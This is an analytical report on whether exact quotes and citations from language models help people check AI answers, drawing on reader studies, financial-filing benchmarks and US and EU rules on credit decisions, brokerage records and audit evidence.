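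By contrast, in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants accepted or declined an AI system's verdict on each of eight claims, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. People who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while people who said they relied less on it used the evidence more. Readers who rely heavily on the AI, and so most need to check its verdicts, may therefore be the least likely to do so.

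Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who didn't open the supporting information, so their results probably overstate how much the paragraphs help in ordinary use, where some readers won't look at them.

### Two ways to check 100 answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the reader checks. A system gives 100 answers, each with a quote, and 10 of the answers are wrong. Three of the quotes don't occur in the source, two given with correct answers and one with a wrong answer.

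The first reader checks only that each quote exists, while the second also checks that it establishes the claim. The second reader finds that 18 of the remaining correct answers include a detail that the quote doesn't cover, and that the quote fails to establish 7 of the remaining wrong answers. The other two wrong answers pass her check because the quote omits a qualification, as in the earlier example of a company that will repay its loan only if it sells its warehouses.

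| Result | Checks that the quote exists | Checks that it establishes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 88 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| Answers set aside | 3 | 28 |

The first reader has achieved almost nothing. If he had accepted every answer without looking, 10% would have been wrong. A program could also have done his check. Yet he may feel more confident because he confirmed that 97 quotes were genuine.

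The second reader's method takes far more time. If each lookup takes 3 minutes, she needs about two and a half hours at 40 seconds per answer, while the first reader finishes in 26 minutes at 10 seconds per answer. Quotes that covered every detail of a claim would spare her 18 of her 28 lookups, which are for correct answers whose quotes are incomplete.

The first reader would score higher in a study that treated set-aside answers as rejected and reported only overall accuracy. He made the right decision on 89 answers and she did on 78, even though he accepted nine wrong answers and she accepted two. Overall accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and looking up a correct one as equal mistakes, but accepting a wrong answer is usually much worse.

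### Questions that remain untested

No published experiment appears to have compared the same freely written answers shown with a verified quote, a source marker, or neither, where some answers contain planted errors that an exact quote can hide, so the effect of the quote itself is uncertain. None of these studies tests whether a label such as "verified quote" leads readers to think that software has verified the answer.

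Very little of this evidence comes from professionals. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed summaries of medical texts with a tool that flags possible errors and missing content. With the tool, coverage of important omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The share of omissions that the clinicians found themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Flagging omissions would address a weakness of quotes, which don't show what a summary leaves out, but results from three co-authors can't show how other professionals would respond.

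Errors were also far more common in these experiments than most people would accept at work. About half of the basketball summaries and 30% of the answers about wildlife contained an error. A person who checks hundreds of genuine quotes and finds nothing wrong may gradually stop reading them, and studies that last less than an hour can't detect this. This risk matters for firms that rely on employees to supervise an AI system every day.

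None of the studies tested whether readers mistake a supporting quote for the reason the model gave its answer. The closest finding is that explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although participants believed that a different AI had written the explanations. Those explanations could not have been the first AI's reasons, so a quote that a model presents as its own justification might mislead readers more.

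A researcher could test whether readers take a supporting quote to be text the model used. Participants would see an answer with a quote that supports it and predict whether the model would have given the same answer without that passage. Rerunning the model without the passage would show how often they were right. Half of the participants could see the quote labeled "text that supports this answer", and the other half could see it labeled "text the model used". If both groups made the same predictions, careful labeling would not be enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

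## Tests on financial documents

Company filings are a hard test for quotes because the text needed to interpret a figure is often elsewhere in the document. In recent tests, models quoted a line accurately but took the wrong number from it, or gave the right digits in the wrong unit. Some financial systems combine quotes or citations with better search, extra training or code that does the arithmetic, and a few have large reported gains. None of these tests shows how much the quotes contribute.

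### Why a genuine line can give a wrong number

To interpret a figure in a table, a reader needs its column heading and units, and sometimes a footnote many pages later. A quarterly report usually gives figures for both the quarter and the year to date, each next to the previous year's figure. Items with similar names, such as net sales and net income, can have very different values.

Companies also restate figures. Suppose the company in the invented filing later corrects its fiscal 2024 revenue from $386.5 million to $380.0 million. Each figure is an exact quote from its filing, but the first gives revenue growth of 6.6% and the second gives 8.4%.

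Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested how often models make such mistakes when they have to quote. Ten openly available models, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions about recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages. For 875 questions, one of the pages contained the answer. For the other 125, the correct reply was "not found".

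The model had to give a value, its scale (such as millions) and a page number, and quote the line containing the value. Software checked that the quote appeared on that page and contained the value. The correct answers came from XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings.

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a correct value with a valid quote for 82.7% of the answerable questions, and the worst did so for 17.1%. Across all ten models, 5,293 answers to these questions passed the checks with a correct value and 944 passed with a wrong one, so about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong.

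In 57% of the wrong answers that passed, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. Another 30% used a figure from a different period or column of the correct line, and the remaining 13% used a figure from a different item. In one wrong-column error, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. It quoted "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145" and answered −2,874 million, but the correct figure was 3,145 million. The quote contains four figures but no column headings, so a reader couldn't catch the error without opening the filing.

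Both tables and ordinary prose were difficult for the models. They were right 79.2% of the time about current-period figures in the main financial statements, but only 41.4% of the time about numbers in prose.

Letting a model retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed and significantly increased that number for four models. A model can pass the check by quoting a line that happens to contain its wrong value. After retries, about 24% of the passing answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave to answerable questions were wrong. Developers should therefore not treat a new quote after a retry as evidence that the model has corrected its answer.

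Reasoning at length before answering worked better. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the number of wrong answers that passed fell from 110 to 61. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones would probably make fewer of these errors.

### A growth rate that no quote contains

Many financial questions ask for a figure that the filing never states. The two growth rates from the invented filing are examples:

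total growth = (412.0 − 386.5) / 386.5 = 6.6%

growth without the acquired $18.0 million = (394.0 − 386.5) / 386.5 = 1.9%

Neither percentage appears in any span, so the model can quote only the inputs. Exact quotes show that the filing gives $412.0 million and $386.5 million for the two years, but they don't show that the model used the right formula. A model that mistakenly divided the increase by fiscal 2025 revenue would get 6.2% and could give the same quotes.

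The quotes also don't show whether the model used the right measure. The figure of 6.6% for total growth is correct, but it doesn't answer the question that was asked. If the model doesn't quote the note, a reader can't tell whether it never received the note, overlooked it or treated it as irrelevant.

Even the 1.9% depends on an assumption about when the company bought the business, because the note doesn't give the date. If the company bought it during fiscal 2024, that year's revenue might include, say, $5.0 million from the acquired business. The existing businesses would then have grown from $381.5 million to $394.0 million, or 3.3%.

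*FinanceQA* (2025) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o1, on tasks resembling an analyst's work. The models answered 32% to 45% of the basic questions correctly, but only 2% to 4% of those that required an assumption because information was missing.

### A fuller record

A system can give the reader more than a list of quotes. For the growth of the existing businesses, a fuller record might look like this:

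| Part of the record | Value | Unit and period | Source or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: total revenue | 412.0 | US$ millions, fiscal 2025 | "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025" |
| B: earlier revenue | 386.5 | US$ millions, fiscal 2024 | "compared with $386.5 million in fiscal 2024" |
| C: acquired revenue | 18.0 | US$ millions, fiscal 2025 | "Fiscal 2025 net revenue includes $18.0 million from an acquired business." |
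| Calculation | 1.9% | Fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025 | (A − C − B) / B, which software executes |
| Assumption | – | – | The acquired business added nothing to fiscal 2024 revenue |

The note is both an input and a qualification here. The record should also quote other qualifications, such as a restatement or a change in accounting method, even if they contain no number used in the calculation.

Software can check the quotes, confirm that each value appears in its quote, and repeat the calculation. If the figures come from a table, the model should also quote the column heading and the statement of units, as Nandula suggests. A person still has to judge whether the formula answers the question and whether the filing contains another relevant note.

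Some recent benchmarks require parts of such a record. *Fin-RATE* (2026) requires answers to show every calculation step and use only exact numbers from the source as inputs. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives an automatic zero to work that uses the wrong filing, the wrong period or a mixture of periods.

An executable calculation can also show that the recorded values produced the answer. They did if software computes 1.9% from them and the system displays that result. But the calculation doesn't show why the model chose those inputs and that formula. The model might have remembered the growth rate from a press release and chosen them to reproduce it.

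### FinanceBench and newer benchmarks

Islam and colleagues introduced FinanceBench in 2023 to test models on questions about real filings. The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 companies, according to *Bad Genius* (2026), and 150 of them are public. The filings behind the public questions average about 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

In the best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the questions, as *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) recounts. This result is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since 2023. The 81% also combines wrong answers with refusals, which are much less dangerous to someone who would act on the answer.

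The public questions give a rough idea of how often quotes alone could answer a question. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 questions whose source documents were available. Only 53 (38%) ask for a single data point that one quote could supply. Another 47 need complex calculations from several figures, and 9 more also ask whether the result is good or healthy.

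Newer benchmarks involve more steps. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) has 928 questions, and 30% need more than one source. Most answers are very short, but graders check an average of 17 criteria per question. On records that the paper labels "RD-clean", nine models scored between 84.1% and 87.6% on calculation, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. Each model's score covers a different subset of 181 to 444 records, so these are not overall accuracy rates. They suggest that current models can often do the calculation, at least on the selected records.

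### Turning quoted facts into values for code

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system that converts filings into a ledger of facts before anyone asks a question. Each row follows a fixed schema that includes the company, measure, value, unit, scale and period, along with a quote and the quote's character positions. When a question arrives, the system retrieves relevant rows and passages, and a language model writes Python code to calculate the answer from them.

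Ordinary software, not a language model, parses the tables. It keeps the headings above each row, so "Inventory" becomes "Assets > Current Assets > Inventory". It also does not apply a table-wide "in millions" label to per-share figures.

For facts in prose, a language model extracts the value and the supporting quote. It also labels the value as an actual figure, a limit or part of a formula. The label prevents the code from treating the 2.25% in "SOFR plus 2.25%" as a complete interest rate, when it is only an addition to a benchmark rate.

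The system then looks for the quote in the passage. If it finds no exact match, it can accept a match on the number alone or a fuzzy match on more than 55% of the words. It also checks that at least 30% of the main words in the measure's name appear in the passage.

These fallbacks are risky. If the model misquotes the revenue sentence as "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2024", the exact match fails, but the number matches and "revenue" occurs in the passage, so the fact could enter the ledger under the wrong year. The paper also describes a second reading that confirms the period, which should catch this error. In the final ledger, 74.5% of rows had an exact match and 24.5% had only a partial one.

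Agand tested the search and the code separately and together, on about 170 questions from three benchmarks:

| Search method | Answering method | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector search | Language model reasoning in prose | 39.2% |
| VeNRA | Language model reasoning in prose | 37.4% |
| Ordinary vector search | Python code | 40.4% |
| VeNRA | Python code | 49.1% |

Neither component made much difference on its own, but together they raised the score by 9.9 points. On the FinanceBench questions, which made up about half of the test, the score rose from 24.4% to 40.0%. The sample is small, and the paper lists two different Gemini models as the baseline, so the baseline's strength is unclear.

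The paper also reports a hallucination rate of 1.2% for the full system, but this covers only wrong answers that contain an unsourced number. The system failed to give the exact answer to 50.9% of the questions, so nearly all of its failures involved no unsourced number, and a quote check would do little about them.

Footnotes remain a problem because, as Agand acknowledges, a reference such as "See Note 12" loses its context if the search doesn't retrieve the note. In the invented filing, the code could then calculate 6.6% from two correct rows, with no sign that a third was missing.

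VeNRA also uses a small model to check finished answers. Agand trained the model on financial records with planted errors, such as a figure from a neighboring column. When tested on pairs of correct and altered records, it judged both records correctly in 93.0% of pairs. It also caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors, but it rejected 18.5% of valid answers. The test used the same kinds of planted errors as the training, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

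### Accepting an audit warning only with evidence

A quote can be exact and on topic but describe a problem that no longer exists. For example, a filing may mention a material weakness (a serious flaw in a company's financial controls) that the company has since fixed. Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, trained a model to flag nine kinds of audit risk and support each flag with an exact phrase from the filing. The risks include fraud, restatements and doubt about whether the company can stay in business.

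Their software decides whether a phrase e is acceptable evidence for a category k:

Gₖ(e) = q(e) · sₖ(e) · vₖ(e) · (1 − z(e))

Each term is 0 or 1. The term q is 1 if the quote is exact, sₖ is 1 if the section and context fit the category, and vₖ is 1 if the phrase supports that kind of risk. The term z is 1 if the phrase describes only the past or a problem the company has fixed. If any check fails, the product is zero, so a string match alone is never enough. If no phrase passes, the model should abstain.

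The test set had 310 filings from companies that did not appear in the 1,352 training filings.

| Model | F1 for flagging any risk | F1 for categories with accepted evidence | Claims without accepted evidence | Outputs in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-8B | 95.3% | 87.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 64.3% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Fino1-8B, a finance model | 27.8% | 35.8% | 60.6% | 21.9% |
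| Fin-R1, a finance model | 7.5% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before audit training | 13.0% | 34.3% | 65.2% | 10.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only informative baseline. The other models usually failed to follow the required format, and Liu and Chen counted malformed outputs as failures, so these models' low scores are weak evidence of how well they understand audit risk.

Even the comparison with DeepSeek is biased toward VERA-8B, because the same evidence rules determined both its training examples and the test scores. If the rules miss a real risk, VERA-8B has learned to miss it too, while another model that reports it loses points. The results show that a small model can learn these rules well, but not that experienced auditors would agree with its flags.

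The system can also send uncertain cases to a person. It handled 258 of the 310 filings automatically, with a reported error rate of 1.94%, or about five filings. None of the 182 automatic negatives was wrong, so the errors were apparently among the 76 automatic positives, even though every claim in those positives had accepted evidence. Liu and Chen did not certify the system because it failed the statistical test they had set.

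### When the check uses the same wrong text

A quote check can pass even when the text the model received contains an error or describes the wrong company. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a research prototype. In the prototype, Python calculates figures and records them in numbered notes, and Mistral-7B writes an answer that cites notes and passages by number. Code then checks that each cited note or passage exists and that each number in the answer appears in the notes.

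When the researchers asked about NVIDIA's revenue and Alphabet's outlook, the system answered both questions with sample data about AMD, which it attributed to NVIDIA and Alphabet. Both answers passed because their numbers matched the notes. Exact quotes would have helped only if they named the company or if the software compared the company in the source with the one in the question.

Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how much the choice of comparison text matters. They took 60 questions about filings and changed the key figure in each source passage, for example by raising it 18%. Mistral-7B then answered every question incorrectly. Its repeated answers agreed with one another about as often as before the change, so checking for agreement did not reveal the errors.

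| Model | Errors caught by checking the altered passage | Errors caught by checking the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (60 questions) | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 questions) | 68% | 90% |

The original passage is a best case because the researchers knew it was correct and contained the answer. A deployed system would have to download the filing again or look up the figure's XBRL tag. It would still miss some errors. The remaining 23% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers passed because the wrong figure also appeared in the original passage.

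The study also compared language models with Python on financial calculations. Mistral-7B solved 29 of 100 problems, the newer Ministral 3 8B solved 72, and GPT-5 solved 49 of the 50 it received. Python necessarily scored 100% because it also produced the answer key. The problems supplied the numbers, so they don't test whether a model can find the right figures or decide which adjustment to make.

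### Page citations and refusals in a tax system

Declining to answer is another way to avoid unsupported claims. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about US federal, California and New York tax documents. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model writes the answer, and every paragraph must cite a document, a page range and a retrieved passage. If a citation is missing, the software prompts the model again, and eventually declines to answer if the citation is still missing. It also declines if the best passage is not similar enough to the question.

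The system doesn't have to quote, and it converts each table row into a sentence that repeats the column headings, so a reader may not find the same wording on the cited page.

On 55 questions, the cited text reportedly supported the claims 94.5% of the time, and 1.8% of claims had no evidence. When the documents lacked the information, the system declined to answer 88.0% of the time. These results are good for a small model, but the questions excluded numerical tax calculations.

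The similarity rule would also work poorly for some questions about filings. The revenue sentence is very similar to a question about the growth of existing businesses but can't answer it alone.

Shanivendra says that the design substantially reduces unsupported claims, but compares it with other systems only in words. There is no score for the same system with citations switched off, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

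### Separating quotes from other improvements

None of these studies gives the same model the same documents and tools, with and without a requirement to quote. The reported gains come from other changes, or from several changes at once:

| Change | Result | Why it doesn't isolate quoting |
|---|---|---|
| VeNRA's search replaces ordinary search, with code in both cases | Correct answers rise from 40.4% to 49.1% | The new search finds different passages and also supplies the ledger facts |
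| Supervised training turns Llama-3.1-8B into an early version of VERA-8B | F1 for categories with accepted evidence rises from 34.3% to 86.4% | Training teaches the categories, the quotes and the output format together |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash reasons before it answers | Correct answers with valid quotes rise from 70.9% to 82.3% | The model has to quote in both cases |
| Python replaces Mistral-7B for arithmetic | Correct calculations rise from 29% to 100% | Neither method uses quotes |

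Nandula's questions would suit the missing experiment on whether quoting changes accuracy. A researcher could ask each model once for the value alone and once for the value and a quote, then score only the values. Having to find the exact line might make a model read more carefully, or it might distract the model from the units.

Requiring quotes could also raise or lower the abstention rate, and the 125 questions without an answer would show which. A model that can't find a suitable line may be more likely to reply "not found", or it may quote a line for the wrong year. Even with quotes required, 73 of the ten models' 1,250 answers to these questions were invented figures that passed every check.

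To measure error detection, the researcher would count how many wrong answers the quote check rejects and how many correct values it rejects because of a faulty quote. Both counts are needed because a check can catch many errors simply by rejecting many answers. A third run could also require the column heading and the units. This is probably the most useful addition, because 87% of the wrong answers that passed had a unit error or came from the wrong part of the correct line.

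## Quotes as records and reasons in financial institutions

Financial institutions need both records and reasons from a system that justifies its answers. An analyst or auditor needs to trace a statement to a document. A borrower whose application a bank has refused needs to know why, and a validator who tests the bank's model needs to know how it reaches such decisions in general. A checked quote works well for tracing a statement but poorly for explaining a decision, because it can be genuine and relevant without having affected the decision. Official texts use similar words for both needs, so a bank could meet one and believe it had met the other.

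### A source for a figure and a reason for a refusal

Suppose an analyst uses the revenue figure from the invented filing in a report. Her supervisor opens the quoted sentence, sees $412.0 million and approves the figure. He doesn't need to know whether the model took the number from that sentence, from a summary table or from memory, because the quoted sentence gives the report the source it needs.

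Now suppose a bank has a language model assess loan applications. One applicant's file contains a letter from her employer, her bank statements and a credit report. The model recommends refusal and quotes the letter: "The contract ends on 30 June 2027." The quote is exact, and it supports the claim that her job is temporary. She might conclude that she should find a permanent job and apply again. To learn whether that would help, the bank could edit the file and rerun the model, with results like these invented ones:

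| Change to the file | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | Refuse |
| The contract is permanent | Refuse |
| Monthly debt payments are $1,400 instead of $1,800 | Approve |

Her debts explain the refusal better than her contract does, although the quote was accurate. The bank should run each version several times, since the output can vary.

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would change the output. In one of their examples, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. They think such statements may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations.

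The validator wants to know whether the model treats temporary contracts sensibly across thousands of applications, and whether its recommendations are stable. She can't learn this from a quote from one file, though a large sample of quotes might suggest patterns to test.

A bank can avoid much of the problem by not letting the language model decide. The model could extract monthly debt payments of $1,800 and monthly income of $4,000, with a quote for each, and ordinary software could calculate the ratio:

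1,800 / 4,000 = 45%

If the bank refuses anyone above 40%, the reason for the refusal is the rule and the two figures. The quotes show where the figures came from, and the applicant can use them to spot a mistake, such as a debt she has already repaid.

### What the BIS paper asks of an explanation

The Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published *Managing explanations*. The paper gives its authors' views and imposes no duties. It defines explainability as the extent to which people can explain why a model produced an output, and interpretability as the extent to which they can understand how the model's inner workings led to that output. The paper acknowledges that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round.

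A quoted rationale meets neither definition by itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of existing techniques, including that explanations can look plausible but not represent the model's actual decision. They make the same point about the reasoning that language models write out, and it applies equally to quotes a model selects.

The paper mentions retrieval only briefly, as a way to make a language model more reliable by confining its output to a set of documents. "Confining" is too strong, because models can also answer a lot from parametric memory. But the paper is right to treat retrieval as a safeguard rather than an explanation. The paper suggests that regulators could allow some high-performing models that fall slightly short on explainability if firms add safeguards such as repeated testing, monitoring and human oversight. Quotes would help with human oversight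 because they let a person check an answer quickly.

### US rules on reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if an applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

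To meet this duty, the lender must state the reasons it actually used, not just reasons that the documents support. If it refused the applicant because of her debts, a notice that gives her temporary contract as the reason is wrong, even if it quotes her employer's letter exactly. The rule also doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so a short phrase such as "length of residence" can be enough. A quote therefore adds detail that the notice doesn't need, and it doesn't show that the lender acted on the stated reason.

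If a loan officer makes the decision instead, the reasons must relate to the factors in the file that she actually reviewed. The quote is a good record of her reason if she read the letter and refused the loan because of it, but not if she simply accepted the model's recommendation. Studies of readers suggest that people often accept wrong answers when a model explains them well.

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its examiners a framework covering generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own). One factor in the framework's risk rating is explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as the ability to trace an output back to reasons good enough for the bank's legal duties, such as the adverse action notices that lenders send after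 a refusal.

This description combines the two needs. Even if a bank could trace every recommendation to a quoted rationale, that rationale might not meet Regulation B's test for the notice. The framework creates no new requirements, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that using AI doesn't change a bank's existing legal obligations. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

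### Withdrawn guidance on model risk

Older work on AI in banking often relies on US model-risk guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. *Managing explanations* includes it among current guidelines, but the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents the agencies rescinded. The OCC also withdrew the model-risk booklet in its handbook for examiners.

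The replacement guidance has little to do with quoted rationales. According to the OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), it excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which doesn't fit a system that answers questions in prose. The agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, but they don't appear to have done so by late November 2026.

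Examiners were asking about AI anyway. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection. In October, two people told Reuters that regulators wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

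Quotes are more useful for questions of that kind. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, one consideration in the OCC's November framework is whether a bank keeps records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. For a question-answering system, a sufficient record would probably include the question, prompt, retrieved passages, model version, answer, quotes and results of any checks. The quotes alone would leave out passages that the model received but didn't cite, which are often what an investigator needs.

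Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, according to the framework, validating a system at a single point in time has a weakness, since the system's outputs can vary and its vendor can update the model. A string check has an advantage here because it runs on every answer. But it would still pass answers that take the wrong figure from a correctly quoted line, a common error in tests on filings.

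### Supervision and records at brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. In its 2024 Regulatory Notice 24-09, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The rules most relevant here cover supervision, records and communications with the public.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. Quotes can help by saving a supervisor from searching a 143-page filing for one number, but the firm still needs procedures and someone responsible for applying them to meet the rule.

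FINRA Rule 4511 requires firms to keep the books and records that securities rules prescribe, for at least six years where no other period applies. A quote that is shown on screen and then discarded does not help a firm meet this requirement. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version they used and when. A firm that follows this advice would keep its quotes as part of the output, but it would also have to keep the retrieved passages to show what text the model was given.

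Rule 2210 sets the strictest test of a quote's content. It requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and it forbids firms to omit a material fact or qualification if doing so would make the communication misleading. Suppose a broker told clients that the invented company's existing businesses grew by 6.6% and quoted the revenue sentence. The quote would be verbatim, but omitting the note about the acquired business could still put the firm in breach.

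### European rules and their dates

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A system that only answers questions about company filings would normally fall outside this category. The duties for high-risk systems of this type were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.

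Article 86 of the Act gives a person a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Although Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also delayed the rules for classifying those systems. The right will therefore probably take full effect on the later date too.

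A quoted rationale could help explain the "main elements" if it contained the facts that mattered. It would not show the system's role, such as whether the model made the decision or only summarized the file for a loan officer.

Lenders already have a related duty under EU data protection law. In a 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court said that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A quote from the person's file can't provide this counterfactual information.

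### What auditors mean by evidence

Auditing standards show how much judgment remains after someone has confirmed a quote. In the United States, auditors of public companies follow AS 1105, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard that requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of a misstatement is higher. Appropriateness measures the quality of evidence and depends on whether it is relevant and reliable.

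Suppose an auditor wants to confirm the invented company's revenue, and an AI system offers her the sentence from the filing.

| Question | What the quote provides |
|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | Yes for total revenue. For the growth of existing businesses, only with the note about the acquisition |
| Is it reliable? | Only weakly. The company wrote the sentence, and AS 1105 generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable |
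| Is it sufficient? | No. One sentence can't establish a total that thousands of sales make up |
| Does other evidence contradict it? | Unknown. AS 1105 counts contradicting information as evidence too, and the auditor has to look for it elsewhere |

The quote proves that the filing reports revenue of $412.0 million, which may be all an analyst needs. The auditor has to check whether the filing is right, so she can't use the filing itself as her main evidence.

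Quotes from other documents can be more useful to her. If a sales contract reads "Title passes to the buyer on delivery", the exact words matter, and a system that finds the clause among hundreds of contracts saves a lot of time. She still needs a delivery record to decide whether a sale in the last week of December belongs in that year's revenue. She also has to consider completeness, meaning whether the company left out transactions it should have recorded, and a quote from a recorded transaction is poor evidence that none are missing.

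### Explanations in a professional format

Lawyers and business writers often state a conclusion first and then defend it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, propose that AI systems do the same. Their prompt makes a model state its answer, list two or three specific facts from the text, explain how they support the answer, and state the answer again. They relate this to a distinction in legal theory between arriving at an answer and defending it, and they aim only at the defense. The format could suit an analyst's report, but a rejected borrower wouldn't learn from it what led to the decision.

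The financial part of the test used only 128 phrases from financial news. Four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions about the phrases' sentiment. None of the questions involved a company filing, a calculation or a credit decision. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

| Prompt | Accuracy on financial phrases |
|---|---|
| Answer, justify, conclude | 95.5% |
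| Answer from retrieved passages | 95.3% |
| Answer only | 94.3% |
| Chain of thought | 92.7% |

The lead over chain of thought is about 14 of the 512 answers, and the lead over the retrieval prompt is about one answer. This is weak evidence that the format makes models more accurate on financial text.

The study also scored explanations with simple pattern matching. One score for faithfulness counts phrases such as "based on" and "according to", and another rewards numbers and quotation marks. Neither compares a quote with its source, so an invented quote could raise a score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can score well while containing factual errors, and that structured justifications may make incorrect answers more convincing. They left evaluation by human experts to future work.

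Removing the instructions about stating and separating the conclusion lowered accuracy on the financial phrases to 35.1%, which is surprisingly low for yes-or-no questions. Many responses may have lacked a clear yes or no. If so, part of the reported benefit comes from making answers easier to grade.

### What companies report from deployment

The best-known deployment claim comes from Endex, which builds an AI agent for financial firms. Its chief executive, Tarun Amasa, says on Anthropic's page introducing Citations that the feature reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" and increased references per response by 20%. Anthropic sells the feature and Endex sells a product built on it, so both benefit from a good result.

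The page gives no sample size, definition or method. The sample size matters because even if Endex found no errors in 100 responses, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The figure also combines invented sources with formatting problems, so most of the original 10% could have been formatting problems.

Some improvement is easy to believe, because software copies the cited text. But the claim of 0% doesn't cover sentences that are in the source but don't support the answer, and the 20% increase in references doesn't show that the extra ones were useful.

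The same page has a statement from Jake Heller of Thomson Reuters, whose CoCounsel product serves legal and tax professionals. He says the feature makes citations easier to build and maintain than the company's own version did. He also says it helps minimize the risk of hallucination, but gives no figures. Anthropic reports that in its internal evaluations, the feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with custom systems. The 15% is the best case, and the page doesn't identify the custom systems.

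There appears to be no independent evaluation of these claims, and no published trial in which a bank or investment firm used the same system with and without quotes. A firm considering such a product could run its own test on a few hundred questions that its analysts have already answered, including some that depend on a footnote and some that the documents don't answer. Reviewers who don't know which system produced each answer could check it against the full filing. They would need to count unsupported claims and missing qualifications separately from broken references, because the Endex figure covers only broken references.
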